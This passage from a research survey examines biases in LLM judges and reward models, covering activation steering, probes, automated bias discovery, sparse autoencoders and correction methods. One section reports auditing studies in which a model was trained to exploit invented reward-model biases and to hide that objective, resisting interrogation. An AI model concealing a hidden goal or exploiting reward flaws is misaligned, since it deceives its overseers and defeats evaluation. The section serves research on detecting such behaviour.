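Xu and colleagues argue only that moving activations along the direction is sufficient to change the score, not that cues normally change scores this way. Subtracting the direction comes closer to testing whether they do, and about half of the shift remained afterward. Cues may produce the rest through the other dimensions, or it may remain because one value of α cannot suit every answer. Activation patching along specific paths could separate these possibilities.

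### Predicting a lowered score

If a cue detectably changes a judge's activations, software could flag a doubtful score without needing a cue-free version of the answer for comparison. Xu and colleagues trained a logistic regression to do this for Llama 3.1 8B. It predicts whether the score is at least one point lower than it would be without the cue, based on how far the activation at each layer extends along two estimates of the bias direction.

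They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the predictor rates a random answer that lost a point as riskier than a random answer that did not, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

The table shows the AUC on new questions from the six benchmarks in the training data and on three benchmarks outside it. The complex model is a large set of decision trees that also uses other properties of the activations. The text-based detector is GPT-4o mini, which read the answer and estimated whether a judge would mark it down.

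| Predictor | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Bias directions only | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Complex model | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Text-based detector | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Across all test questions, the text-based detector scored 0.63. The simple predictor did worse than the complex one on familiar benchmarks but better on unseen ones, where the complex predictor's extra features apparently helped little. With five other choices of unseen benchmarks, the simple predictor's AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.83.

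However, the comparison with GPT-4o mini is uneven because the activation predictors learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-4o mini received only an instruction. A text classifier trained on the same examples would show how much of the advantage comes from the activations.

The unseen benchmarks also paired new questions with the kinds of cues the predictor was trained on, and four of the seven cues are short notes or prefixes inserted by template. The predictor has not been tested on reviews written in a user's own words or on cues missing from its training data.

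The detector may also be detecting the cue more than the error. In a separate task, activation features distinguished answers with an unfavourable cue from answers without one with an AUC of 0.97, whether or not the score had changed. A detector that recognises only the cue can still appear to predict errors well. Suppose that 1,000 answers have no cue and 1,000 have one, and that 400 of those with the cue lose a point. The detector rates these 400 above the 1,000 answers without a cue and ties them with the other 600. Ties count as half, so its AUC for predicting errors is (1,000 + 300)/1,600, or 0.81.

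The paper's definition leaves unclear whether the main test included clean answers. Even if it didn't, recognising the type of cue would help predict which scores are wrong, because bad reviews lower scores by 1.56 points on average and an emotional tone by only 0.07. Computing the AUC separately for each cue, using only answers that contain it, would show whether the activations reveal which individual scores are wrong.

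### Position heads and a direction for length

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied a much larger set of 64 open models and intervened in the activations of 41 judges, mostly while these judges compared two answers.

Researchers traced part of the position bias to a small number of attention heads. Disabling the heads with the largest effect reduced the bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so their effect was not specific to one set of questions.

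For length, they trained a linear classifier to predict the length cue from the judge's activations and used the classifier's weights as the direction. This avoids the selection problem in Xu and colleagues' method because the direction depends on the lengths of the answers, not on whether the verdict changed. Projecting the direction out changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, slightly past zero. Adding such directions reversed the verdict in about 67% of cases, but that figure means little without the reversal rate for random directions of the same magnitude.

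Removing the length bias did not change the judges' agreement with human labels, possibly because longer answers are often better, so ignoring length corrects some verdicts but makes others wrong.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared two ways of finding where a verdict forms. In 34 of 39 judges, replacing an activation could reverse the verdict at an earlier layer than the logit lens could read it. The median depth was 58% of the way through the model for replacement and 91% for the lens. These depths are rough because the study tested only ten layers and 8 to 12 pairs per judge, but they suggest that a correction applied where the verdict first becomes readable may come too late.

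### Preferences missing from the verdict

In the same study, Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict still contains the information for the right one. They used the adversarial part of LLMBar, in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. Averaged over both orders of the answers, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's activations, without changing the judge. The probe agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

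Most of this gap could be due to length. On this benchmark, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time. The probe was trained on the benchmark's labels, so it could have learned this rule. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the linear influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%. With shuffled labels, it was 50.7%. On pairs balanced for length, a probe was right 68.4% of the time and the judge's verdicts were right 48.2% of the time.

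These lower figures are the better estimate of how much the verdict leaves out. They are well above chance, so the activations contain information about which answer people prefer that the measured surface features don't capture. Unmeasured features, or more complicated effects of length, may account for some of this information.

The probe's advantage varied widely between benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that they could predict it from how well length alone predicts the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of them. The length column is for a classifier that uses only the lengths.

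| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 |

This table uses a simpler probe that reads the verdict as it develops across the layers, so its LLMBar figure is below 84.6%. Where length does not predict the labels, judging both orders and averaging worked slightly better than the probe and needed no labels. The probe also gave no clear advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric.

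This pattern may arise because surface features mislead the verdict most on the first two benchmarks, leaving more to recover, or because those benchmarks give the probe an easy rule to learn. The drop from 84.6% to 68.6% suggests that both contribute. A probe trained on LLMBar lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 29 points, as one would expect if it had partly learned patterns specific to LLMBar.

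The probe's confidence can also help people decide which verdicts to check by hand. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the least confident cases step by step and averaged the accuracy on the remaining cases across the steps. On LLMBar, the average was 0.82 with the probe's confidence and 0.43 with the judge's own. On JudgeBench, the probe was no better (0.56 against 0.57). Like the failure predictor, the probe needs labelled examples that resemble the cases it will be used on.

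Mukherjee and Sitaram point out that researchers can decode a preference from a judge's activations even if the judge never uses it, so these findings don't show that a judge knows the right answer and ignores it. In their data, the layer at which an intervention could first change the verdict was nearly uncorrelated (0.06) with how much a probe gained.

### Steering away from self-preference

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) applied steering to self-preference, using two methods to find the vectors. One averaged the differences between a judge's activations when its choices were biased and when they were unbiased. The other used gradient descent to learn a vector that made the unbiased choice more likely when added to the judge's activations. In the reported example, the researchers added the vectors at layer 14 while the judge compared news summaries, both with and without being told who wrote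 them.

Steering changed the verdict in up to 97% of the biased cases, but it also made legitimate verdicts unstable, including some where the judge had rightly preferred its own answer.

A high success rate on biased cases doesn't by itself show that steering has removed a bias. In every such case, the judge has chosen its own worse answer, so the right correction is always to choose the other one. A vector that made the judge reject its own work regardless of quality would correct all of these cases. It would also overturn every correct verdict in favor of the judge's own answer, so steering has to be tested on those verdicts too.

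The result also does not show whether self-preference comes from recognition or familiarity, because either could cause the difference between the biased and unbiased choices used to build the vectors. Some of the biased choices may be guesses of the kind that Roytburg and colleagues identified, and a vector built from them would partly represent uncertainty. A more direct test of recognition would compute a direction from prompts that differ only in the claimed author, then subtract it when the prompt names no author. If self-preference fell, the judge was probably inferring who wrote the text.

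### Whether bias and judgment are separable

The side effect on legitimate verdicts could arise because the judge represents bias and quality in overlapping ways. In the two-number example, suppose the judge uses the first number to assess quality. Subtracting 3v with v = (0, 1) turns (3, 4) into (3, 1), which leaves the first number at 3. If v were (0.6, 0.8), the result would be (1.2, 1.6), and the first number would fall to 1.2. The correction would then damage the judge's assessment of quality even if researchers had estimated the bias direction carefully.

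Yet legitimate verdicts can also become unstable when the two are perfectly separate. An unlabelled answer at (1, 2) has no bias to remove, but subtracting 3v, where v is the original direction, still moves it to (1, −1), which is lower than any unlabelled answer in the example. If the judge's score depends on both numbers, that answer gets an undeserved penalty. This happens because the same correction is applied to every answer, and steering only when a detector finds the cue would avoid it.

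Other results don't rule out either explanation. When Xu and colleagues required a closer match to the original ranking of the answers (a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the original scores), steering removed 38 to 45% of the shift instead of 52 to 62%. Stronger correction therefore disturbed the judge's ranking. Mukherjee and Sitaram, however, removed length bias without changing overall agreement with human labels. Length may be easier to separate from quality than self-preference is, but overall agreement can also stay constant when many verdicts change in opposite directions.

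Researchers could test for overlap by measuring the angle between a bias direction and a quality direction, such as the vector that Feldhus and colleagues computed from grammar ratings. If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, a weaker or more selective correction should protect legitimate verdicts. Otherwise, researchers could remove only the part of the bias direction that is perpendicular to the quality direction and count how many biased and legitimate verdicts change. If this still corrected the biased verdicts without changing the legitimate ones, it would be good evidence that bias and quality are separable in that judge.

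## Discovering biases that nobody has listed

Perturbation tests and bias directions both start from a cue that a researcher already suspects, so they can miss biases that few people would suspect. For example, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking when the paper was written, often scores an answer higher when it has extra spaces between words.

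Working through a list of known biases also leaves others in place. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found the familiar biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and a new one towards styles typical of particular models.

Researchers can miss a bias towards even a listed cue if they test it on the wrong prompts. Wang and colleagues found that, on a broad mixture of 512 prompts, the Skywork model favoured bold text but none of the six other kinds of formatting they tested. On 64 prompts that asked for a how-to guide, it also strongly favoured lists.

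### A loop built on the judge's mistakes

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for biases. Their method, BiasScope, needs the judge under study, a stronger "teacher" model, a starting list of seven biases and two sets of answer pairs with known better answers. They used Qwen2.5 72B as the teacher, RewardBench for the search, and JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of objectively right and wrong answers, for the final check. Each round has five steps:

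1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each search pair so that it displays one bias from the list.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choices. The software keeps the pairs that the judge got wrong.
3. The judge explains its faulty reasoning at greater length, which is meant to bring more of the underlying bias into view.
4. The teacher reads these pairs and explanations, names the biases it finds and merges similar ones.
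5. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites every worse answer in JudgeBench to display it. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the list for the next round.

Lai and colleagues ran up to four rounds of BiasScope on seven judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It accepted between 14 biases (for Qwen3 8B) and 48 (for Qwen2.5 1.5B). The accepted biases include a preference for novel information and a preference for answers that match a source word for word. Rewriting answers to display the accepted biases raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

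The number of accepted biases depends heavily on the set-up, so it does not measure how many biases a judge has. For Llama 3.1 8B, BiasScope accepted 29 with Qwen2.5 72B as the teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with GPT-OSS-20B. In a separate one-round test on Mistral 7B, the number rose from 12 to 27 when Lai and colleagues used a whole dataset instead of a quarter of it. The lists also contain near-duplicates and long-established biases. The 14 biases listed for Qwen3 8B include an "educational value bias", an "educational bias" and length bias.

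### An increase of any size

BiasScope accepts a candidate bias if it raises the judge's error rate at all. For Qwen3 8B, it accepted "moral licensing", roughly a tendency to let responsible-sounding caveats excuse harmful content. The judge's error rate was 37.1% on pairs altered to test for this bias and 36.7% on the unaltered pairs, a difference of two or three mistakes in 620 pairs. In later rounds, the error rate on the unaltered pairs was also 37.1%, so the same candidate would have failed.

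The rule also tends to produce false alarms, because random changes to the verdicts of a judge that is usually right will make more correct verdicts wrong than wrong verdicts correct. Suppose a rewrite doesn't push the judge consistently in either direction but makes it guess on 10% of the pairs. The error rate on those pairs rises from about 37% to 50%, which raises the overall rate by 1.3 points. BiasScope would probably record a new bias, although the rewrite had only added noise. Noise is less likely to explain most of the biases accepted for Qwen3 8B. All except moral licensing and a "stereotype bias" raised the error rate by 3.8 to 10.1 points.

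A real increase can still have a cause other than the bias the candidate is named for. The teacher may also have made the wrong answer longer, more fluent or occasionally correct. To check the last possibility, Lai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to test whether the "worse" answer agreed with the better one. It flagged agreement in 8.5% of rewritten pairs and 6.6% of original pairs, so wrong answers becoming correct could explain at most about two percentage points of the increase.

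Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. In a check on RewardBench, the rewritten answers were about 30% longer than the originals and raised the Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. The Mistral judge's error rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1% after cutting. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the whole explanation, because answers rewritten only to be longer produced even fewer errors after cutting (24.6% for Llama and 29.9% for Mistral). They are right, but cutting the extra text removed most of the increase in errors. It also removed whatever else the teacher had added at the end, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from length.

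A better control would have the teacher rewrite each answer to the same new length without introducing any particular bias. BiasScope would then accept a candidate only if it raised the error rate clearly above the control's.

### What the explanations leave out

BiasScope takes its candidates partly from the judge's explanations, which rarely mention the labels that affect verdicts. This probably narrows the search. Judges' explanations usually cite clarity or completeness, and the accepted lists include many related names, such as "elaboration bias", "information bias" and "explanation bias". The teacher also receives the answers, so it can in principle identify a cue that the explanation omits. Using explanations to find candidates does not undermine the accepted biases, because the final step uses only verdicts.

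The longer explanations in step 3 contribute little. Without them, BiasScope accepted 25 biases instead of 27 for Qwen2.5 7B, and 43 instead of 48 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Running the loop without any explanations would show how much the first ones contribute.

The search's narrowness matters most when it finds nothing. Lai and colleagues also started the loop from five social biases (gender, race, pronouns, culture and names). After one round on three judges, almost none of the newly accepted biases were social, which they take to suggest that judges are largely unaffected by social biases. One round is weak evidence for that, especially if judges do not mention social cues.

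### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, from biases that BiasScope had found in Qwen2.5 1.5B. They rewrote each JudgeBench pair in ten ways and kept the 1,341 versions that Qwen3 32B judged wrongly in both orders. People then removed pairs whose two answers were equivalent, which left 1,178. The table shows error rates in per cent.

| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro |
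|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4 | 67.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4 | 47.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9 | 20.4 |

The average rise is 25.9 points, but the filter accounts for part of it. If Qwen3 32B cannot solve a problem, it may fail on all ten versions, and all ten then enter the benchmark. JudgeBench-Pro therefore contains a larger share of hard problems than JudgeBench, and other judges would do worse on those problems even without rewriting. A fair comparison would use the original versions of the pairs that survived the filter. Even so, GPT-4o's error rate of 74.7% is far above the 50% that guessing would give, so the rewritten answers must be misleading it.

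### A stricter search

Wang and colleagues used a similar loop on the Skywork reward model, with a much stricter test for bias. Because a reward model writes no explanations, they showed a language model several scored answers to the same prompt and asked which attributes were more common in the high-scoring ones. Another model then rewrote answers to add or remove each attribute. An attribute counted as a bias if adding it raised the average reward while Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for people, preferred the version without it. A language model then proposed variations on the most promising attributes for the next round.

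These variations revealed the bias toward extra spaces. One sampled answer contained a typo, which led to the candidate "minor spelling or typographical errors". Such errors lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 on average, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it even more. But the variation after that, extra spacing, raised the score by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, while Claude chose the triple-spaced version in only 3% of comparisons.

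Testing many candidates produces some successes by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the final candidates on new prompts, using three models for the rewriting, and applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates. With 40 candidates, an uncorrected p-value would have to be below 0.00125 to count as significant at the 5% level. After a manual check, 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics went into a last test on unseen prompts, and 10 passed for both the reward model and Claude. The other seven failed although they had already passed a corrected test, partly because the last threshold was stricter. Many of the biases that BiasScope accepted after a single uncorrected comparison might also fail such a test.

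The loop's description of a real bias can be too narrow. For questions about made-up events, one description was that the reward model gives higher scores to answers with a short quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected that the bias was broader and tested answers with specific but false details of any kind. Such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, although Claude chose the answers containing them in only 15.6% of comparisons.

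Because the search relies on Claude, it can find only biases that Claude doesn't share with the reward model. If Claude shares one of the reward model's biases, it will prefer the same answers, and the candidate bias won't qualify.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model can propose only biases that it can put into words, and it tends to propose familiar ones. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by starting from vectors. It is a small network that turns a vector x into a list of features z, most of which are zero, and then tries to reconstruct the vector from them. If x̂ is the reconstruction, training minimises

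‖x̂ − x‖² + λ · Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its weight. Suppose λ is 0.1. A reconstruction that uses two features with strengths 3 and 1 and leaves an error of 0.2 has a loss of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. One that spreads a total strength of 8 over many features and leaves an error of 0.05 has a loss of 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85. Training therefore favours the first. Many recent versions drop the penalty and set all but the K largest features to zero.

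Because only a few features are active at a time, each often corresponds to one recognisable property, such as text in Arabic. Researchers usually have a language model name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. It cites a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which a classifier using the autoencoder's features did no better than one using the original activations. This is unsurprising, since the features are computed from the activations and cannot contain more information. But an autoencoder produces a list of properties for researchers to test, whereas they can train a classifier only after choosing what it should detect.

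### Features on which judges and people differ

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied this to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They collected 27,734 pairs of answers that people had compared, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer, and had the three judges compare the same pairs.

Wedgwood and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its content, then trained an autoencoder with 32 features on the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The method works on closed judges because the vectors do not come from the judges. It finds properties of the texts that correlate with a verdict, not the computation that produced the verdict. It cannot detect a bias towards something outside the texts, such as their order or a label, and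 it may miss details that barely change an embedding, such as extra spaces.

GPT-5.1 described each feature from the five pairs in which that feature was strongest. A smaller model then used only the description to predict which answer in each of 100 other pairs showed more of the feature. Of the 32 descriptions, 18 passed this test, compared with 4 when Wedgwood and colleagues used principal components instead of an autoencoder.

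The autoencoder's features were more readable but predicted the judges' verdicts less well. Their AUC was 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Features from a network trained to predict the verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of them were readable. The readable features therefore leave out most of what drives these judges' verdicts.

For each readable feature, Wedgwood and colleagues estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length and the other features constant. All three judges favoured answers that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embrace flexibility and uncertainty, whereas people tended to prefer the latter. Claude and GPT-5.1 also favoured answers that fulfil harmful requests about 6 points less than people did.

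Part of GPT-5.1's apparent self-preference may be a preference about refusals. GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. The feature for fulfilling or refusing harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people did not.

A judge that disagrees with people is not necessarily biased. It may be right to favour a refusal that users dislike, and human preferences can also be unusual. In an analysis of legal advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 70% on the main dataset. One of the most consistent differences was that users rated automated replies with links to outside resources highly, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. Votes for such replies may reflect the forum's customs more than the quality of the advice. Because the analysis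 shows only correlations, the features it identifies are best treated as candidates for perturbation tests.

### Sparse features inside reward models

With access to a reward model's weights, researchers can train the autoencoder on the model's own activations. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this for two small reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Their autoencoder has 16,384 features, far too many to read, so they ranked them by the score

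sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the total activations of feature i in the preferred and the rejected answers. C is the average total across features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If a feature totals 300 in the preferred answers and 100 in the rejected ones, and C is 100, its score is 200/500 = 0.4.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the highest-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and kept the 32 that got a 5. On 500 random features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

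This filter removes features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers but are unrelated to safety. Those are the features most likely to represent a bias, so someone searching for biases could use the same ranking and examine the features with low ratings instead.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model. Their design, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model's layers, converts the activation at the last token into sparse features, and computes the score as

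r = Σ zᵢ · wᵢ

where wᵢ is a learned weight for feature i. Each score is therefore an exact sum of contributions. For example, a feature that GPT-4o described as technical or analytical content, including calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.0008. Developers could go through the features with large weights and look for ones that should not matter, then change those weights.

But SARM's feature descriptions are often too broad to show whether a feature is a problem. A positive weight for calculations is reasonable if it rewards careful working, but it is a bias if it rewards any answer that contains numbers. SARM is also a new reward model, so its features do not reveal the biases of existing judges.

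Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable sparse features that raise the reward. They found this less fruitful than their language-model loop, but think it deserves more study.

### Explanations that must work in both directions

A third approach trains a separate model to explain a reward model's scores. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, gave an explainer pairs of answers and asked what the higher-scoring answer does that the reward model might like. They then tested each proposed behaviour, which they call a mechanism, in two ways:

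- They added the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score.
- They removed it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score.

The second test catches an error that the first one misses. Suppose the rewriting model improves every text it rewrites. Adding a confident tone might then raise an answer's score from 1.2 to 1.6 even if tone itself has no effect on the reward model's scores. But removing the tone from the other answer would also raise its score, say from 2.5 to 2.7, so the mechanism would fail the second test. BiasScope only makes additions to the worse answer, so it does not guard against this error.

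He and colleagues used the results to train the explainer further, rewarding it for mechanisms that passed both tests. On new pairs from three reward models, 38 to 48% of the trained explainer's mechanisms passed, compared with 35 to 38% of GPT-4o's. Roughly a quarter would pass if each rewrite were equally likely to raise or lower the score. The training helped, but more than half of its mechanisms still failed, though they may have sounded convincing.

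To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, filtered the mechanisms by these tests and grouped those that remained. They arrived at six candidates:

- padding with text that adds little
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating details from the user's request
- adding related topics that the user did not ask about
- more decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer look credible

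Most of these are finer versions of cues that existing tests cover, such as length and confident wording, but the last is more unusual. In He and colleagues' example, a user asks how accurate an updated model will be, and the altered answer adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence". Nothing in the question supports that number, so a judge that prefers the altered answer is rewarding an invented detail, as the Skywork model did with made-up events. Fifty pairs are too few to show how common any of the six is, but developers can use them to build training data for correcting the reward model.

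The approach needs a score that can change in small steps. It should also work for judges that write text if researchers use the expected rating instead of the printed one.

### Testing a search with planted biases

A researcher can check whether a discovered bias is real by testing it on new prompts, but it is much harder to know what the search missed. For example, *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for simple patterns, such as a minimum length or a number of list items. Without any hints, it found that apologetic refusals strongly predict the preferred answer in the safety part of RewardBench 2. In the part on precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant. That part may contain no superficial patterns, or only ones that the method cannot express.

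Planting a bias solves this problem, because the researcher then knows what the search should find. Wang and colleagues planted biases by raising the reward for answers with a certain attribute, such as an opening "Sure" or a bulleted list, and added random noise. The first step of their search often proposed the right attribute, even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. It did best when the attribute was neither rare nor nearly universal in the sampled answers. They ran only ten trials per condition and did not test the full loop.

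Anthropic ran a larger exercise of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which four teams investigated a chat model with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They had then trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

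Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could test their methods on it. An automated interrogator almost never got the model to reveal its objective, even when the interrogator had been told what it was. Techniques that make a model write as someone other than the assistant also failed, although one had worked in 11.4% of samples from the original model.

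A sparse autoencoder was more useful. One of its features became active when the model exploited quite different biases, such as quoting a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places or recommending films. But this feature also responds to chemistry and machine learning in the ordinary Llama model, and Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether finding it would have led an audit team to the secret. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares a model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, recovered several of the planted biases from tokens such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate". The token "AI" also ranked highly, which points to the biases' common theme.

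These results show that methods with access to a model's internals or token probabilities can find traces that questioning the model misses. They provide little evidence about whether these methods can find biases in judges, because the auditors examined a chat model that had learned false claims about reward models, and no judge in the experiment actually favored chocolate.

The same design would work for judges, because the experiments with lists and bold text showed that a few training examples are enough to plant a bias in one. Researchers could plant several biases in a judge, including one that depends on wording, one that applies only to certain topics, and one that depends on something outside the answers, such as a source label. Other researchers would then search for the biases without knowing what they are.

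Scoring should be strict. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), which plants preferences in chat models, an auditor must name the exact preference, such as one for owls, and "the model seems to like animals" counts as a failure. For a judge, "prefers detailed answers" should likewise not count as finding a planted preference for numbered references. The judge will also have biases that nobody planted, so researchers need a second copy trained on the same data without the planted examples. A bias that the search reports in both copies may be one of these, and a perturbation test on new prompts can confirm it.

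## Correcting a judge once a bias is known

Once researchers know that a judge has a bias, such as giving higher scores to responses with bold text, they can change the judge, change how they read its output, or adjust only the final statistic. Few of these corrections require knowing what caused the bias. They differ mainly in what they change and in what the user needs to apply them.

| Correction | What it changes | What the user needs |
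|---|---|---|
| Editing the model's internals | The computation of the score | Model weights and a named cue |
| Further training | The weights | Model weights and labelled pairs that contain the cue |
| Expected rating | How the score is read | Token probabilities |
| Scores from several layers | How the score is read | Model weights |
| Several judges | The number of verdicts | Judges that make different errors |
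| Statistical correction | The reported rate | Human labels |

### Switching off formatting features

Steering subtracts the same vector from every answer, including answers without the cue. Sparse features allow a more selective edit, because a feature that responds to bold text is inactive in an answer without any. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used such features to correct reward models that favour Markdown, the simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. Their method has four steps:

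1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 answers in Markdown and makes a plain copy of each by removing only the markup.
2. The reward model reads both copies. A sparse autoencoder converts its activations into features, and the software averages each feature over the tokens of the answer.
3. The software divides each feature's average increase under Markdown by how much that increase varies between pairs, after rescaling both numbers to run from 0 to 1. It keeps the ten features with the highest scores.
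4. When the model scores a new answer, the software sets these ten features to zero, converts the features back into activations and lets the later layers continue from there.

Dividing the increase by its variation in step 3 favours features that respond consistently. A feature with an increase of 0.8 and a variation of 0.2 scores 4, while one with an increase of 0.9 and a variation of 0.6 scores 1.5.

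Sun and colleagues used existing autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which their six main reward models are based. These autoencoders reproduced the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers, so they searched only those layers. Most of the 100 strongest candidates were in layers 1 to 3, which is plausible for markup visible in single tokens. One feature responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. GPT-4o mini had described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", so someone choosing features by their descriptions could have missed it.

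The test was RM-Bench, which has three levels. On the Easy level the better answer also has the better formatting, on the Normal level both answers have the same formatting, and on the Hard level the better answer is the plainer one. A judge that ignores formatting should be about equally accurate on all three. The table shows the six reward models' average accuracy in per cent, calculated from the paper's figures.

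| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

SteerRM narrowed the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs from 41.9 to 29.5 points. By that measure it removed about 30% of the bias, though accuracy fell by one point when the formatting was equal. Among pairs that differ in formatting, the gain on Hard pairs outweighs the loss on Easy ones only if the plainer answer is better in at least 41% of these pairs overall.

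The last row of the table shows a simpler method, in which Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer they edited. They attribute its failure to entanglement, meaning that the difference also contains information about quality, and conclude that effective correction requires sparse features. The near-random accuracy on the Normal level suggests that information about quality was lost. But in two of the six models, accuracy fell to about 20% on Easy pairs and rose to about 81% on Hard ones, so the subtraction had reversed the formatting bias. The edit was also crude, because they subtracted the full difference repeatedly, from plain answers as well as formatted ones. A weaker subtraction at a single layer, or a projection, would be a fairer comparison.

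The ten features have to be chosen separately for each judge. When Sun and colleagues applied the features chosen for a Skywork reward model to a Tulu reward model, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy pairs and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal pairs. The two models share a base model, so they probably represent formatting similarly but use it differently in their scores.

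SteerRM also worked on a small Gemma-based reward model, which gained 5.7 points on Hard pairs and lost 4.3 on Easy ones. In a test of another cue, adding polite phrases to the worse answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%.

### Editing only the reward head

A reward model's last step, the reward head, multiplies the final activation h by a vector of weights w and adds a constant to get the score. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) change only w. They use sparse features to decide how to change it, but do not switch any features off.

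BiasReducer first trains an encoder, similar to a sparse autoencoder, on about 54,000 preference pairs from Skywork. It reserves one feature for each of seven cues: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. In an ordinary autoencoder, the meaning of each feature has to be worked out after training. Training makes BiasReducer's length feature, for example, track differences in word count and move in the right direction when a model rewrites an answer to be longer or shorter. An extra feature absorbs changes common to all rewrites. The representation is only loosely sparse, since half of the features stay active.

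For each cue, Liu and colleagues compute C, the direction in which activations tend to move when the cue's feature increases. They then edit the weights:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

Suppose w = (2, 1) and C = (0, 1). An answer with activation (3, 4) scores 2·3 + 1·4 = 10. With λ = 1, the weights become (2, 0) and the answer scores 6, so the second number no longer affects the score. With λ = 1.5, the weights become (2, −0.5), so a larger second number now lowers the score.

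The software tries twelve values of λ from 0.125 to 2 and picks the one that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs by more than 2 percentage points. For a new dataset, it ranks the cues by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. One version applies only the edit for the top-ranked cue, and the other combines up to four edits. Choosing the edits requires the new dataset's answers but no labels.

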